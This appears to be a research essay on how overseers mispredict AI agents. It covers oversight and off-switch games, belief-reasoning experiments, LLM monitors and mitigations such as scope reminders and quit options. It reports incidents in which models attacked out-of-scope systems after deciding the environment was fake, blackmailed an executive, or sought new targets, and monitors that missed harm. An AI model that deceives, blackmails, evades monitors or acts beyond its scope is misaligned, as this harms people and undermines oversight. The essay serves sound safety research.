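*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies an AI that must decide whether to raise a problem only it can see. The human privately knows the reward, which is how much each outcome is worth to her, while the AI privately knows the quality of the action it proposes. Both receive the same payoff, so neither has a reason to deceive the other.

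The moves come from *The Oversight Game* (2025), an earlier model without this private information. The AI chooses whether to play or ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust or oversee the AI if it asks.

| AI | Human | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plays | Either choice | The action goes ahead |
| Asks | Trusts | The action goes ahead, less the cost of asking |
| Asks | Oversees | The human can stop the action, less the costs of asking and overseeing |

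In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. With the broken bracket, the grasp has a 70% chance of toppling the stack (a payoff of −1,000) and a 20% chance of dropping the item (−700), so the average payoff is −840. With a sound bracket, the average is +430. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and overseeing carries none.

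The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the bracket is broken, so for her the grasp is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Under what Tong calls the myopic rule, she decides from this figure alone and learns nothing from the robot's decision to ask. She would stop the grasp only if she thought the chance of a broken bracket was above 430 ÷ (430 + 840), or about 34%, so at 30% she would allow the grasp even if the robot asked. The robot expects this, so it goes ahead with a grasp it knows is dangerous rather than lose 100 by asking a question that would change nothing.

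The best arrangement for the two as a team is to agree that the robot will ask only when the bracket is broken. The question itself then tells the operator that it is broken, and she stops the grasp. One complication is that the robot doesn't know how much she minds accidents. It gives a 50% chance that she would want to stop a dangerous grasp, and otherwise assumes she would rather let it go ahead. Asking pays as long as this chance is above 100 ÷ 840, or about 12%. Compared with never asking, the team gains an average of

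*0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96*

for each proposed grasp. The operator's 30% affects the size of the gain but not whether the robot should ask, because under the agreement it asks only when it already knows the bracket is broken.

The region of avoidable harm lies between the two rules, where the chance that the operator would want to stop a dangerous grasp is above 12% but her own estimate of the danger is at most 34%. The robot knows enough to prevent the accident and the operator has the power to do so, but it happens because she doesn't treat a question as evidence. Tong describes the same problem with a coding agent that has found a hidden flaw its proposed change would expose, and a chief executive who can't read the code.

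Tong assumes that the robot is never wrong about the bracket. A short extension of the calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the robot also asks about a fraction *x* of sound brackets, and the operator, if she is the kind who minds accidents, stops those grasps too. The average gain becomes

*96 − 0.7 × x × (0.5 × 430 + 100)*

which stays positive until *x* reaches about 44%. The agreement can therefore survive many honest false alarms. It offers no such protection against a robot that asks, or keeps quiet, for reasons of its own.

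Repetition can also fix the problem. If the bracket stays broken, the operator learns from the results, and with Tong's figures any outcome of a single dangerous grasp raises her estimate above 34%. But that grasp usually topples the stack. The robot can instead ask now, knowing that she will ignore it this time, so that she accounts for the danger in the next round. Tong proves that always asking about dangerous grasps beats never asking if future rounds matter enough, but the best policy over many rounds is still an open problem.

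### When an agent with private information defers

Tong's robot stays silent because asking carries a penalty and the operator won't listen. But an AI can have reason not to ask even when asking carries no penalty and the human is perfectly rational.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a robot three moves: act without permission, wait for a human to approve the action or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Only the human knows what she wants. A robot that is unsure whether its action would help her should wait, because a rational human will stop it only when the action would do harm. This assumes that she knows everything relevant that the robot knows.

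*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, a user wants to delete some files and an AI has code to do it. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives them both the payoff shown, and not running it gives them both zero.

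| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The average payoff over all four cases is then 1. The user and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The user then knows that any code she is asked about is modern, so she blocks it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. This raises the average payoff to 7/4, although the AI now acts without permission half the time.

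The AI can always defer without loss when the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer when it knows everything the human knows. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can reduce deference rather than increase it.

They show this with a version of the example that has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code.

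| | Code A | Code B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the AI should ask about both types of code. She agrees only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If she can see the full number, she can block code B on version 1.0, where it would do the most damage, and allow it elsewhere, provided she knows the code is B. The AI can tell her this by asking only about B and running A without permission. The better-informed user therefore gets fewer requests, and the average rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI kept asking about both.

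An overseer could therefore be wrong to treat a drop in requests as a sign that an agent has become less cooperative. Some people, like Tong's operator, ignore what a request reveals. Garber and colleagues find that the odd effects on deference persist with such people, and that giving them more information can even lower the payoff. An AI trying to help them might then have an incentive to keep them less informed.

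These results assume that the human and the AI interact for only one round, that asking for feedback doesn't itself lower the payoff, that the human is rational, and that the payoff captures what she wants. Garber and colleagues don't know how often real situations resemble their examples. If the payoff omits something the human cares about, an AI that avoids her veto to maximise that payoff may do real damage.

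Other work weakens the case for relying on an agent's own reasons to defer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a robot overseen by an only partly rational human will stay under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews two more problems. An agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. An agent that starts with wrong assumptions about the human's values or rationality may not defer at all.

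*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids these calculations by ranking deference above the task. If deference has a large enough weight relative to the task, the AI always waits when it can, whatever either side knows. This makes the AI much easier to predict, since the overseer can know that it will wait without knowing what it has found. But a human who lacks the AI's information may still approve something harmful. In the first file-deletion example, always waiting in silence also lowers the average payoff from 7/4 to 1.

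Deferring leads to a loss when the agent can't share what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. In the first example, it needs to say only whether the code is legacy or modern. The user can then run the code only when it suits her system, and the average rises to 2. When communication is limited, however, allowing the AI one more possible message makes it defer less in some games. The disk agent needs to convey very little. It can stop before deleting B and report that the newer backups are corrupt, and the overseer can test them.

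## Why human and AI overseers mispredict

To predict an agent from its beliefs, an overseer has to get the facts right, know which of them have reached the agent, work out what the agent concluded from them, and know what it wants. The overseer also has to keep anything the agent doesn't know out of the prediction. The table gives an example of each failure and how to recognise it. In every row, the engineer has moved the backup from folder A to folder B and put the customer database in A.

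| What the overseer gets wrong | Example | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The facts | The agent has heard about the move, but the overseer hasn't | The agent's action makes sense once the overseer checks the disk |
| What the agent had access to | The overseer assumes the agent got the engineer's note, but it never arrived | The log of what the agent opened differs from what the overseer assumed |
| Keeping their own knowledge out | The overseer knows the agent never got the note, but still leans towards B | A colleague who hasn't heard about the move reads the same log and is surer of A |
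| How the agent updates on evidence | The agent gets the note but doesn't trust it | The agent has seen the evidence, but its statements or actions barely change |
| The goal | The agent wants to destroy the database | The agent still does something unexpected when it and the overseer share the same accurate information |

It makes sense for the overseer to check for a wrong goal last. An agent that misreads an accurate inventory will also act unexpectedly, so a surprising act is evidence of a wrong goal only after the overseer has ruled out the other errors.

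One failure can have several of these causes. In the hacking exercises, Anthropic was wrong about the internet connection and then, at first, about how Mythos 5 had treated the evidence of it. When the agent shares the overseer's mistake about the facts, as it did there, it behaves as the overseer expects, so the overseer doesn't see the unexpected behavior that would usually reveal the mistake.

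### What a machine can perceive

People usually judge what somebody knows from what that person could see or hear. This works because most people have similar senses, but a robot's senses may be quite different, and its appearance is a poor guide to what they are. Thellman and Ziemke's *The Perceptual Belief Problem* is named after the difficulty of judging what a robot knows or believes about its surroundings from what it perceives.

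*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) tested 155 people with a version of the false-belief task. In the videos they watched, someone asks Pepper, a humanoid robot, where a ball is, and Pepper points to one of two baskets. An experimenter then draws a curtain in front of the robot and silently moves the ball to the other basket. An eye tracker recorded which of Pepper's arms participants looked at before it pointed again, as a measure of where they expected it to point.

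Thirty people saw an opaque curtain. Of the 13 who looked at either arm in time, 11 expected the robot to point to the old basket, so they assumed that it couldn't see through the curtain. Another 30 people saw a transparent curtain. Only 10 of them looked in time, and four expected the robot to point to the old basket and six to the new one. They didn't seem to know whether the robot could see through the curtain as they could.

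A second experiment, with 30 more people, used the opaque curtain and containers that made distinctive sounds. All eight participants who looked in time looked towards the old location. Under the experiment's coding, looking there meant that participants thought the robot had not heard the move, but Thellman and Ziemke interpret the result as showing that participants thought it had. Either the coding or the interpretation must be wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion that people readily credit robots with human hearing.

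The third experiment gave the people from the first one a chance to learn. The robot behind the opaque curtain kept pointing to the correct basket, as if it could see through the cloth, and the robot behind the transparent curtain kept pointing to the wrong one, as if it couldn't. Over five trials, the share of correct predictions was 26%, 64%, 73%, 75% and 69%, so most of the improvement came after a single demonstration. However, participants could have learned a rule such as "it always points to the ball", which would fail if the experimenter changed the scene, without forming any view of what the robot could see.

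In the last experiment, 32 people read a statement about the robot's abilities before each of three trials, for example that it could see through things opaque to humans. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 44% for 33 people who read no statements. The statement clearly helped in the opaque trial, but the overall difference could be due to chance. With only 74 predictions, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

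All these results are based on few predictions, because on average only 38% of participants looked at either arm in time. They also come from videos of one robot model. Thellman and Ziemke expect the results to apply more widely but accept that they can't be sure.

An overseer has even less evidence of what a software agent has seen, because the agent has no gaze to follow. An overseer with the whole inventory open on screen may assume the agent has read it all, even though its file-reading tool returned only the first few hundred lines.

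People can also overestimate a machine's ability to reason about other minds. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a person tries to trick the robot Pepper by moving a ball while it looks the other way. About 19% explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the human was deceiving it, although robots of this kind arguably have no beliefs about other minds. Those participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a bargaining task. People can either overestimate or underestimate this ability in language-model agents, because some of them do reason about what their overseers intend.

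### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed just before landing at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, killing nine people and injuring 120. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had given a false reading of −8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, cut the thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down.

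The autopilot used the right-hand altimeter, which was working, and continued to follow the normal path down to the runway. The autopilot and autothrottle were therefore acting on different heights. The pilots knew they were still in the air, but they didn't realise the autothrottle was behaving as if they had almost landed.

According to the Board's full report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009*, the problem was hidden at first because the aircraft had to join its descent path from above, which required low thrust anyway. An autothrottle with the correct height would have done much the same thing until the aircraft slowed to its landing speed. It would then have added thrust, but this one left the engines idling. The autopilot raised the nose to stay on the path, the speed kept falling, and the crew didn't notice until they got a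 warning that the aircraft was close to a stall.

An overseer can't tell that a system has bad information while it behaves as a well-informed system would. The warning sign comes when the two should behave differently, and the crew were busy at that moment. Misprediction wasn't the only cause. The Board also found that the crew should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet and that they didn't carry out the stall recovery properly.

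The captain's display showed the false height that the autothrottle was acting on. But a pilot who reads −8 feet in mid-air will conclude that the altimeter is broken. To predict what the autothrottle would do, the crew had to know both that it was receiving this figure and that it would treat the figure as valid.

A language model is more flexible than an autothrottle, but an overseer can misjudge its response to evidence in the same way. Suppose the disk agent has read the inventory and is 95% sure that the backup is in A, with the rest split evenly between B and C. It then reads an unsigned message that puts the backup in B. The overseer knows that the message describes a later move, so to the overseer it settles the matter. The agent may treat it as a second opinion about the same moment. If it thinks such messages are right 60% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to name either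 wrong folder, its probability for A becomes

*0.95 × 0.2 ÷ (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.025 × 0.6 + 0.025 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90*

An overseer who sees in the log that the agent read the message will expect it to go to B, while the agent is still 90% sure of A. Even if the agent trusted the message as much as the inventory, it would be undecided between A and B. An agent may also discount evidence that gets in the way of its task, as Mythos 5 seems to have done, and an overseer could not calculate that from the log alone.

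### The curse of knowledge

Knowing the truth can bias an overseer's prediction even when the overseer is right about what the agent has seen. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. People who know something find it hard to set it aside when they reason about someone who doesn't.

The best-known test in adults is in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007). Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves it to another container, then rearranges the four containers so that the red one is where the blue one was. Participants give the percentage chance that Vicki will look in each container first. Some have read that the violin is now in the red container, and others only that it is in "another container". Vicki knows the same things in both cases, so a difference between the groups' answers should come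 from what the participants know.

People who knew that the violin was in the red container gave Vicki a 34% chance of looking there, while those who didn't know gave her 23%. Those who knew also gave the blue container a lower chance, 59% instead of 71%. A third group, who had read that the violin was in the purple container, showed no such bias. Birch and Bloom concluded that people let their knowledge affect their predictions when they can find a plausible excuse for doing so. Here the excuse is that Vicki might return to the spot where she left the violin.

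Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the task seven more times with a total of 3,074 people, about twenty times as many as in the original. The effect was in the same direction but less than half the size, at 0.20 standard deviations instead of 0.47. People who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container about 26% on average, and those who didn't know gave it 21%, when each experiment is weighted by its number of participants. That is a gap of 5 percentage points, compared with 11 in the original.

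Some of that gap may have another cause. In one of the seven experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also rated the red one higher than the uninformed group did. So did people who had heard nothing about the violin moving. Neither group had been told that the violin was in the red container, so that knowledge can't explain their higher ratings.

Farrar and Ostojić later tested 1,308 people in three experiments and estimated a somewhat larger effect of 0.31 standard deviations (*Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, 2018). In the largest experiment, informed participants gave a 40% chance that the character would look in the true location, while uninformed participants gave 29%. They had expected less bias when the character was unlike the participant, but across the three experiments people were about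 as biased when the character was a dog. Overseers therefore shouldn't assume that they will be less biased when predicting an AI agent because it is unlike them.

In adults, then, the curse of knowledge shifts estimates by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points on this task. If an overseer's unbiased estimate that the agent will delete folder A were 63%, a bias of that size would lower it to between 52% and 58%, which is still ample reason to stop the command.

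The bias may matter more in children. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* raises the question of how much of their trouble with the standard false-belief test comes from an exaggerated curse of knowledge. If much of it does, some three-year-olds may understand that Max is mistaken but be unable to set aside what they know. That would contradict Perner's view that they predict from the facts because they don't yet understand belief.

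The experiments with adults also made the task easy. Participants read a short story about one person's mistake and immediately answered a question about what that person would do. An overseer who approves hundreds of commands a day may never consider what the agent believes, and would then predict its actions using only the overseer's own knowledge.

### When the overseer is a language model

Companies increasingly use language models to monitor other models, because no person can read everything an agent does. These monitors can fail even when they can identify exactly what information the agent lacks.

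*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows some of the results, including those for GPT-5, a 2025 model added in a later version of the study.

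| Model | What the person is aware of | What the person will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Every model in the table almost always identified what the person was unaware of, but did much worse at predicting what that person would do. GPT-5 did worse than o1-preview, an older model.

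An overseer can mispredict an agent by reasoning from facts the agent doesn't know. GPT-4o did this with a story in which Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the snake was dangerous and that the neighbour would put safety first, so it predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. But nothing in the story suggests that the neighbour knows about the snake. A three-year-old who expects Max to look where the chocolate is makes the same mistake.

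The models had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it. When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about awareness into the prompt, its score for predicting actions rose from 67% to 97%.

The low scores on the third question are harder to interpret. In one sense, buying mouldy chips is unreasonable, because the mould is a good reason not to buy them whether or not Mary knows about it. A model that read the question this way would score badly even if it understood her. Still, a monitor that judged agents by this standard might report that an agent had a bad goal when it only had bad information.

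Newer evidence is mixed. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave the violin task to language models in a paper for the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability close to 100% in every condition, showing no curse of knowledge. GPT-4o-mini gave it only 12% to 35%, mostly because it answered where the violin might be instead of where Vicki would look.

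GPT-5 scored perfectly on the violin task but 64% on *SimpleToM*. One explanation is that it recognises the violin task. When Yongsatianchot asked it to predict how people would answer, about half of its reasoning texts mentioned research findings on such tests. The violin story also makes it obvious that Vicki has missed something, while readers of the *SimpleToM* stories have to infer what a character doesn't know. A monitor that watches an agent delete files will rarely get such a clear cue.

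GPT-5 also did well when the task was openly about beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), it completed around 80% of tasks that required planning actions to leave other agents with particular beliefs, true or false, which was more than human participants completed. But *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) found that instructing 16 models that process both images and text to reason about others at a particular depth did not reliably change their behaviour in the expected way. Those trials required models to coordinate through nonverbal signals, so they are only indirect evidence about monitoring. *DialToM* (2026) notes that another benchmark, RecToM, found the same gap between tracking mental states and predicting behaviour.

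*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed results on 2026 models. The models spoke as characters in short scenes, using descriptions that included things the characters couldn't know. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the model has the character answer that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

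To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang gave every scene a twin with a different hidden fact. Leakage is how often a reply contained its own scene's fact, minus how often it contained the twin's. Across 11 open-weight models, leakage was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Ten of the 11 correctly stated, in at least 87% of scenes, that the character didn't understand the foreign speech, but their leakage in those same scenes was 68 points.

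The hidden facts also affected the models' choices about what characters would do. Four of the models chose which of two places a character would search. Changing the hidden fact from one place to the other moved their choices by 49 to 63 percentage points, although the character had no way of knowing that fact.

Most of the leading commercial models did far better. Under the main conditions, GPT-6 Sol leaked at most 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 about 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 9. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, leaking 26 to 36 points for foreign speech in two of the conditions. But leakage also depended on the format. Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage of unheard speech rose from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the instructions, character description, scene layout and question together. For Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, changing the layout alone raised it from 0 to 62. An AI monitor that passes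 a test with one kind of log may therefore fail with another.

Fiction may encourage models to give a character knowledge it lacks, because stories often let the reader understand what a character doesn't. Models leaked nearly as much when Zhang asked them to write the line in the role of the scene's author. Monitoring is a different task from role-play, so a monitor's leakage rate could be quite different. But to predict an agent, a monitor also has to read a full account of the situation and then leave out whatever the agent couldn't have known.

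A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and treat the agent's beliefs as facts. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated and the harm wasn't real.

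## How to reduce the errors

An overseer who knows that the backup has moved, and that the agent hasn't been told, can close the information gap by telling it. They can also leave it uninformed, work out that it will delete folder A, and stop the command, though this takes better modelling of the agent. Or they can take a snapshot of the disk beforehand, so that they can restore the customer database if they fail to predict the deletion.

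### Telling the agent

In the 2026 hacking exercises, nobody told the models which systems were in scope. To see whether telling them would have helped, Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points close to its harmful actions. The investigators added a message that limited the model to the hosts, services and accounts named in its task, and varied how many turns came between the message and the action.

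| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
| --- | --- |
| No reminder | 0% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Immediately before the action | 90% |

Anthropic suspects that the model's own activity builds momentum that overrides the instruction, and it saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The replays began after Mythos 5 had already started down a harmful path, so a reminder might work better in a fresh run. Even so, a single line at the top of a long task looks like weak protection. The tool itself is a better place for the reminder. When the disk agent issues a delete command, the tool could print the folder's current contents, repeat what the agent is allowed to delete, and ask the agent to confirm.

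The wording matters as well as the position. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, models respond reliably to explicit signals such as a tool error but often miss implicit ones, such as an instruction to mark records as both resolved and not resolved. An error message stating that folder A has changed since the agent read the inventory should therefore work better than a new date that the agent has to notice.

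A scope reminder is an instruction, so these results don't show that Mythos 5 changed its mind about whether its targets were real. That may not matter to an overseer who only wants to prevent the attack. But a new fact given just as late might not stop an agent as often, since Mythos 5 mostly carried on despite evidence that its target was real.

### Letting the agent stop

Some of the models in the incidents went looking for new targets after losing the old one. Anthropic tested whether the internal research model would have preferred to give up by replaying its incident with new instructions, which let it end the task with a command if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The investigators required a valid justification and promised the model that it would lose nothing by stopping. The model gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target had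 shut down. When the replay started later, at the point where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

The difference suggests that the option to abandon the exercise works best early, before the agent has found something else to attack. The command for abandoning it also has to work. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command failed.

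*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) compares an ordinary prompt with two that let the agent quit, and reports that selective quitting makes agents safer. One of the two only mentions the option, while the other requires the agent to quit if it can't rule out bad consequences for any action it might take next. Taken literally, that rule would stop a disk agent from deleting anything, since somebody might always need the folder, so an overseer has to choose how much unfinished work to accept.

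Giving an agent the option to stop helps when it is stuck, because it removes the pressure to explain away whatever is blocking the task. The option does little for an agent that doesn't know anything is wrong. The disk agent with the old inventory, for example, thinks it knows where the backup is, so it has no reason to stop.

### When the agent has to stay in the dark

Giving the agent all of the overseer's information would ruin some tests. A hacking exercise is pointless if the prompt contains the flag, and evaluators who tell an agent they are checking can't find out how it behaves when it thinks nobody is. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far less often when it had concluded that it was in an evaluation.

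Evaluators can still withhold a fact rather than state a falsehood. A misinformed agent is less likely to look or ask than one that merely lacks a fact, and anyone who later predicts its behaviour has to remember what the evaluators told it. The hacking prompts misinformed the models by accident. "You do not have internet access" was meant to contain the models, but it was worded as a factual claim and it was false. Anthropic accepts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the claim may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real.

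Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Unlike a description of the agent's surroundings, an instruction does not become false when somebody misconfigures a machine. It also makes the agent easier to predict, because the overseer needs to know only whether the agent obeys, not whether it believed the description. However, an agent that is forbidden to do something may infer that it is possible.

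A test built around an invented company has to include some falsehoods. The evaluators can at least list the false statements they gave the agent, so that anyone who later reads the transcript predicts the agent's behavior from what it was told rather than from what is true.

### Predicting twice

When the overseer can't inform the agent, or can't be sure that the message got through, they need a prediction that allows for what the agent is missing. The following procedure combines the objective-reasons and belief-desire models:

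1. List the facts that the decision depends on.
2. For each fact, record what the agent has had access to, when it had access, and whether anything has changed since.
3. Predict what the agent would do if it knew all the facts.
4. Predict what it will do given only its own record.
5. If the predictions differ, hold the command and check by hand.
6. Where it matters why the agent chose as it did, change the evidence in a copy of the run and see whether the action changes too.

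Suppose the disk agent is about to issue its delete command at 11:00.

| Fact | What the agent has | When it got it | State at 11:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to delete | The old backup, from the operator | 8:55 | Unchanged |
| Where the backup is | Folder A, from the inventory | 9:00 | Folder B since 10:00 |
| What folder A holds | The backup, from the inventory | 9:00 | Customer database since 10:00 |
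| Whether newer backups work | Nothing | Never | They passed a test last night |

The overseer predicts from the facts that the agent will delete B, but predicts from the agent's record that it will delete A. The overseer holds the command, lists the contents of folder A and finds the customer database there. They can then correct the agent or delete the backup themselves.

The overseer should also hold a command that matches neither prediction. The copy of the agent that misread "A" as "C" has the same record as one that read it correctly, so the procedure predicts A for both, and the overseer can detect the misreading only from the command.

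The evidence for the procedure is indirect. Writing down what the agent knows before predicting its action seems to help, at least for language models, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Gu and colleagues' stories. The curse of knowledge is a reason to give step 4 to someone who hasn't heard about the move, or to a separate copy of the monitor that sees only the agent's record.

A monitor can also make the opposite error and adopt the agent's beliefs, as Anthropic's offline monitor did with Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about half when it couldn't. But removing the reasoning would have made the monitor miss the incident with the internal research model, which it caught only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the actions on their own. Running the monitor both with and without the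 reasoning, and checking whatever either version flags, would have caught both cases.

The procedure can't catch a mistake that the overseer shares. If nobody has told the overseer about the move, both predictions are A and the command goes through. It also can't catch a fact missing from the list, such as the corrupt newer backups that made an agent refuse to delete B. And it takes time, because the overseer has to check by hand the deletions that rely on an outdated entry, which were about a fifth of all deletions in the earlier example of day-old inventories.

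### Changing the evidence

Step 6 tests an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this automatically. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs after each edit.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a small function that produces random numbers. The function took two inputs named "max" and "min" but didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, Gemma gave the wrong range in 1 of 30. The names had misled it, as an outdated folder label could mislead the disk agent.

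A complete investigation costs roughly one to two dollars at the prices Karvonen and colleagues paid. However, most of their cases involve a response to a prompt, while an agent's run can last for hundreds of actions. To replay a run, the overseer needs a copy of the disk or a model that simulates it, and a poor simulation may change the agent's behaviour. Anthropic also points out that a model replayed from the middle of a run may misbehave partly because it is continuing misbehaviour in the earlier text.

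A small number of reruns also leaves the true deletion rate uncertain. If the overseer corrects the inventory and none of 30 copies then deletes A, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, since an event with that probability would fail to occur in 30 independent runs about 5% of the time. Thirty runs without a deletion are good evidence that the inventory caused the original deletion, but they aren't enough to justify running the agent on a live database.

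### Whether explanations help a reader predict

An overseer who can't rerun the agent may have to rely on its explanation. Researchers test explanations by showing readers a model's answer to one question and asking them to predict its answer to a changed version. If the explanation is informative, readers who see it should predict better than readers who don't.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of questions. In a typical pair, the model decides whether a patient has heart disease, and then faces a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as the readers. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model was explaining itself. To allow for how well readers did without help, Mayne and colleagues also calculated

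*(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation produces. A reader who goes from 70% to 79% correct has gained 9 of the 30 possible percentage points, or 30%. The results ranged from 11% to 37%.

Although explanations helped on average, between 5% and 15% of them led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, and explained that it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Explanations of moral choices like this one produced only 6% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for explanations of predictions about diabetes.

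A model's explanations of its own answers may help people predict it less than they help AI readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. AI judges in the same study gained much more, about 15 percentage points for a strong judge and 30 for a weak one. Yet the people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and some gave up a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question. For an overseer who approves commands, more confidence without clearly better accuracy could be worse than no explanation, because a confident overseer is less likely to check.

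The kind of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer a second question about a passage, using different aids taken from the first question.

| What the reader sees | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 points |
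| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| A fluent rewrite of the most influential evidence | About 2 points |

Most of the large gain from reasoning came from help with the passage, not from anything particular to Llama. When the reader used Llama's reasoning to predict the other models, it still gained an average of 18 points, compared with 24 for Llama itself. Hong and Roth's study with human participants found no clear advantage of reasoning over later explanations when AI judges made the predictions, so the ranking in the table may not hold for other tasks.

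Tools that interpret a model's internal activity may not reduce prediction errors. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They then added one of three such tools, and none improved its predictions. The tools changed some of its answers, but the helpful and misleading changes cancelled out. Their outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never contained a statement that one caused the other. The same kinds of tool have worked on models that researchers had trained to hide something, so the failure may be specific to ordinary behaviour whose cause is already visible in the prompt.

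Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models on the results of such experiments. The trained models predicted how edits would affect their own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the outside. But a different model with the same training predicted those effects equally well, so there was no evidence that a model can use information about itself that outsiders lack. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage of this kind. Self-explanations produced 2 to 4 percentage points more of the possible improvement than explanations by other models. The experiments measured different things, so both results could be right.

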